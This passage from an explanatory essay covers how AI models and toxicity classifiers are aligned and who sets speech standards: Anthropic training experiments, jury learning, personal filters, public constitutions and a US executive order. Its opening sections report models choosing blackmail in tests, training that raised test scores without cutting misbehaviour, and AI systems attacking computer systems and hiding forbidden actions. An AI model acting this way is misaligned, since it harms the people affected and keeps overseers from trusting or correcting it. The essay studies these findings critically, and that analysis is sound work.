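The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The situations were of the same kind and the model behaved well in all of them, so the improvement must have come mainly from what the answers contained besides the right choice.

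The last row used a different kind of example, in which a user faced a dilemma and asked Claude for advice. Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the trained model still made harmful choices 19% of the time, so it was the rewritten answers that made the difference, not just the subject of the conversations. (Kutasov and colleagues report in their introduction that the advice reduced the rate to zero, but this comparison implies about 1%.)

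Training on the advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained this way showed the least misaligned behaviour overall on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated assessment. But training on situations like the test improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because a developer loses a way to detect the problem without fixing most of it. Jigsaw's repair for identity terms was similarly narrow.

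The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. With enough of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests they hadn't merely memorised it. But a model could give one answer when asked what Claude thinks and another when asked what it thinks itself, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

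This is good evidence that explanations can help a model behave well in unfamiliar situations, at least for the fairly small models in the experiments. It is weaker evidence about contested speech, because hardly anyone defends blackmail. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution makes it better by Anthropic's standards, but someone who finds the constitution too permissive about offensive jokes, or too reticent about politics, would think the same training spreads a mistake more effectively.

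Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* for every new model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

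The two accounts are compatible, since one method can generalise better than another and still leave serious gaps. A developer who changes a sentence about hateful content therefore needs more than a few test conversations to check the change. A model might follow the new sentence in an English chat but not in Arabic, in a short story, or when moderating a forum for someone else.

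## Who should decide when people disagree?

Even if a model followed its policy perfectly, people would still object to the policy. Somebody has to choose the standard, and that could be a set of raters, the readers, a sample of the public, the company or the government. Whichever it is, some people will have more say than others.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let whoever runs a site decide whose views its classifier should follow. They used the comments Kumar and colleagues had collected, because that dataset records each rater's race, gender and politics. The method has four steps:

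1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4. It combines a language model, which reads the comment, with the kind of system that recommends films by comparing one viewer's ratings with other people's.
2. The site's operator fills 12 jury seats by describing who should sit in them, such as a Black woman or a conservative man.
3. The software picks raters at random who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries.
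4. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. A comment counts as toxic if the verdict is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic".

The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose it predicts an average score of 0.6 from group A and 1.6 from group B. A jury with eight seats for A and four for B averages 0.93, so the comment isn't toxic. Giving one of A's seats to B raises the average to 1.02, and the comment becomes toxic.

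The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes the same prediction for every rater. A version given only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Filling seats by race or gender is therefore a crude way to choose points of view.

Sixteen moderators from Discord and Reddit each designed a jury for an imaginary platform. About three quarters of their jurors weren't white, compared with about a quarter of the original raters. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, and these tended to be decisions about comments that had divided the raters. Some reversals probably came from the jury system's better predictions rather than the choice of jurors, since the two systems differed in both. The study also didn't test whether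 any real community preferred the new decisions.

The main objection is that the dispute just moves to jury selection. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions the company should answer for. They want operators to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it. Also, because the jurors are only predictions, they can't hear an argument and change their minds as real jurors can.

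Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept raters' views separate in a simpler way, by training one language model with an output for each of the 18 people who had labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the raters' majority label slightly better than a model trained on that label did (an F1 of 0.595 against 0.573). On six tests of recognising emotions, neither approach was consistently better.

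The more useful result was a measure of doubt. If *y* of *n* predicted raters say "hateful", their disagreement is

*y*(*n* − *y*) / *n*²,

which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.17 when the model's majority verdict was wrong and 0.05 when it was right, so a site could send the divided cases to a human moderator.

This design requires each rater to label many posts. The Gab raters labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while most of Kumar and colleagues' raters labelled about 20 comments. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) explores one possible solution, grouping raters who tend to agree. But keeping 18 raters' opinions separate in the model doesn't help the minority if the site still decides by majority vote.

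### Letting readers and communities choose

In March 2019, Jigsaw released Tune, a browser extension that let readers set their own threshold for toxic comments. Engadget's *Alphabet's AI-powered Chrome extension hides toxic comments* (2019) describes how readers could hide all comments or allow selected kinds, such as insults or profanity. Tune used Perspective's technology and worked on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit and Disqus.

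The argument for personal moderation tools is that people don't have to agree on one standard. Someone who enjoys a rough debate can read one without imposing it on anyone else. *Take the Power Back* (2026) cites a representative survey of 984 American adults, which found a preference for personal tools over platform-wide moderation. The preference may not be strong, since *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a figure of 52.4% preferring them for hate speech, probably from the same survey.

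Personal filters also matched people's preferences better than a single general filter did in *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026). Rahaman and Sen collected over 26,000 responses to tweets and trained the personal filters on individual users' feedback.

A dial like Tune's is more limited than a jury, because it changes the threshold but not the scores. If Perspective gives a friendly use of a reclaimed slur a score of 0.9 and a polite argument for expelling a minority 0.3, no threshold will show the first and hide the second. A jury could rank them the other way, because it changes whose judgement the score represents.

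Personal filters also do little for the target of abuse. Suppose a post gives a woman's home address and urges people to visit her. If she filters it out, she loses the warning, but the people who might act on it will still see it. Jigsaw said that Tune wasn't meant for direct targets of harassment. Gizmodo quotes Jigsaw product manager CJ Adams as saying that seeing direct threats can be vital for their safety.

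A WIRED article excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023) makes a similar objection to blocking and muting. These tools do little against a group that keeps attacking from new accounts, and they work only after the target has seen the abuse. People can make their accounts private, but if the abuse never stops, they end up excluded from public discussion.

Filters could at least be more informative. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of disabled people who face hate online, cites earlier research in which users wanted clearer definitions of hate, finer controls and more information about what a filter had hidden. These changes would help readers, but they wouldn't stop other people from acting on a threat. Personal settings therefore work much better for swearing and crude jokes, which do most of their harm when people read them, than for threats or incitement.

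A community threshold protects targets better, because a comment that moderators remove disappears for everyone. Moderators also know their members, so a forum for drag queens can allow mock insults that a school's forum bans. People who dislike either rule can go elsewhere. But the target may not belong to the community that sets the rule. Members of a hostile forum can unanimously allow abuse of outsiders, and their agreement doesn't make the rule fair to those outsiders.

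### Settings for an assistant

Companies that build products on an assistant can also adjust it, and so can users. A homework service might tell it never to swear, while a novelist might ask it to. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) describes workshops where participants designed further controls, including sliders for trading one value against another and buttons for telling the model it had misunderstood. These proposals show what some users would like, but the workshops didn't test whether the controls would work.

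*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways for a model to reflect a range of values. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents several reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it takes on a particular perspective when someone asks it to. Under distributional pluralism, its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's.

These approaches suit different tasks. Presenting several views works well when a student asks about abortion, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should write a crude joke about a religion. Matching the public's proportions would be worse, because if 40% of people thought the assistant should refuse, it would refuse 40% of identical requests, and users would get different treatment by chance.

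Steering is the most practical choice for the joke, as long as the user is the only person likely to be hurt by it. When the harm falls on someone else, steering fails for the same reason as Tune. A man who wants 50 abusive messages to send to his former partner will choose the most permissive setting, and she can't change it.

### Asking the public

Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to give everyone an equal vote (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data.

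Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

To prevent a large group from outvoting a small one, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. They then ranked each statement by

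group-aware consensus = *P*(agree | group 1) × *P*(agree | group 2).

Suppose group 1 is twice the size of group 2. If 95% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 support a statement, it has 77% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.38. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56 and ranks higher. The researchers added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the list of principles Anthropic was already using. The cut-off score was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in both groups.

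They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less bias on all nine kinds of stereotype in a standard test, with an especially large improvement for disability. On other measures, the models were similar:

| | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
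| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, in Elo points | 0 | 22 |

Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess. A 22-point lead means raters preferred the model trained on Anthropic's principles in about 53% of comparisons, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

The public's principles also had some odd effects. The model trained on them refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one principle was to choose the response that was "least scary". It also reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. Letting people choose a model's rules therefore doesn't ensure that the model will reflect their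 views.

This experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public can settle disputes this way, because the method dropped statements that divided the two groups. For example, it dropped both a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that it should do roughly the opposite. A different principle is to choose the response that is "least toxic", which nearly everyone can support because it doesn't define toxicity.

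*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a minority makes up 5% of each group and unanimously rejects a statement that everyone else supports, the score is still 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, well above the cut-off.

Participants also didn't decide what should happen when two principles conflict, which left the hardest decisions to the model. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed the principles. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers still hadn't investigated how closely models trained this way follow a given principle.

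### What people choose when they use the models

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to describe what they wanted from AI models and to judge actual answers. The participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023, and most conversations were about their values or a controversial topic. In each one, they rated up to four models' answers to their first message.

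The researchers then simulated what would happen if a small group chose a model for everyone. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to be worse off. When 100 white Americans chose, the average American did slightly better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but people who weren't white did worse.

No model satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the American sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others, though that is well above the 25% expected by chance. People also preferred longer answers and disliked refusals, so some of the disagreement was about style and quality rather than values.

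*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a new analysis of the same data, concludes that the idea of one aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". Almost everyone wanted truthfulness, but they had different ideas of what makes something true. They disagreed openly about safety restrictions and whether a model should seem human. This fits Huang and colleagues' vote, in which broad principles won easily and specific conflicts were left out of the result.

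OpenAI also funded experiments in collective decision-making, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that developers have explored public input without meaningfully adopting it. The experiments covered only some of the decisions the public could make. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues for collective decisions at other stages, starting with whether to build a system for a given purpose at all.

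### Leaving it to the company or the government

One argument for letting the developer decide is that everyone then knows whom to blame. When a standard comes from thousands of anonymous raters or a simulated jury, the developer can say that it only followed their judgement. A single developer can also write a consistent policy, correct it quickly and protect a minority that would lose a vote.

But knowing whom to blame helps only if someone can make the company change. Users can switch assistants, but the people an assistant harms may not be its users. A company also has commercial and political reasons to favour some complaints over others. Facebook, for example, worried about its "conservative partners".

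A government can force a change, and voters can replace the government. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. It allows developers to build in partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

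The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, and any large customer can set conditions. The order's weakness is that the government has to define neutrality, which is part of the dispute. Someone who thinks DEI means fair treatment will see a rule against it as ideological. In Huang and colleagues' vote, a proposal not to train AI on DEI principles failed for lack of support, although the sample was small and the vote took place about two years earlier. A later president could use the same purchasing power to impose the opposite standard. If companies find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model, either standard could spread well beyond the government.

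### Why one assistant raises the stakes

When each site sets its own threshold, a bad decision has limited reach. Someone whose comments a newspaper rejects can post them elsewhere, and people can compare the results of different rules. If 500 million people use one assistant, and its rule about offensive humour suits 98% of them, it doesn't suit the other 10 million. They face the same refusal whether they are writing a novel, a private letter or a speech, and changing websites won't help if every site uses the same assistant.

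Perspective already had some of this effect. Thousands of sites could choose different thresholds, but they all used scores based on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so the sites differed less than they appeared to.

A newspaper has to show all its readers the same comments, but an AI assistant can write a crude joke for one person and a clean one for another. Its developer therefore has the advantage of not needing one standard for everything. The developer still decides how much the standards can vary, so those limits matter more than any one site's threshold.

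### What should users be unable to change?

It is reasonable to start by asking who a setting could harm. Users should be free to permit swearing, bluntness and dark humour in their own conversations, but not threats, help with stalking or instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, because the victims haven't consented. Kirk and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback, since some people's preferences conflict with other people's interests.

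This test doesn't settle every case. A racist joke in a private chat may hurt nobody directly, but the user could post it minutes later. Some people also think it is wrong for an assistant to write the joke even if nobody else reads it. A developer has to take a position on such jokes, and many users will disagree whatever it decides.

### Does legitimacy require agreement?

No detailed rule about offensive speech could win everyone's agreement. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that a fair process can still make a rule legitimate. People may accept a rule they dislike if the process that produced it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

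Hartmann and colleagues also argue that legitimacy doesn't require consensus, which is why they want a successor to Perspective to record disagreements. Without a record, a minority could lose every vote without anyone noticing. Even a well-documented process may be unfair to people who always lose, which is another reason to protect them with limits that users and majorities can't change.

An open process also needs a way to correct mistakes. An appeal is worth making only if the company says which rule it applied and someone other than the original decision-maker can reverse the decision. Targets of abuse also need the right to appeal when a company leaves a comment up.

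Appeals are harder to arrange for an assistant. A user who gets a refusal may not know which rule caused it, or whether the model followed any rule. Reviewers would need to read the conversation, which the user may prefer to keep private. And someone who was harassed with an assistant's help may never learn that it was involved, so a company that waits for complaints will hear more about refusals than about the harm it failed to prevent.
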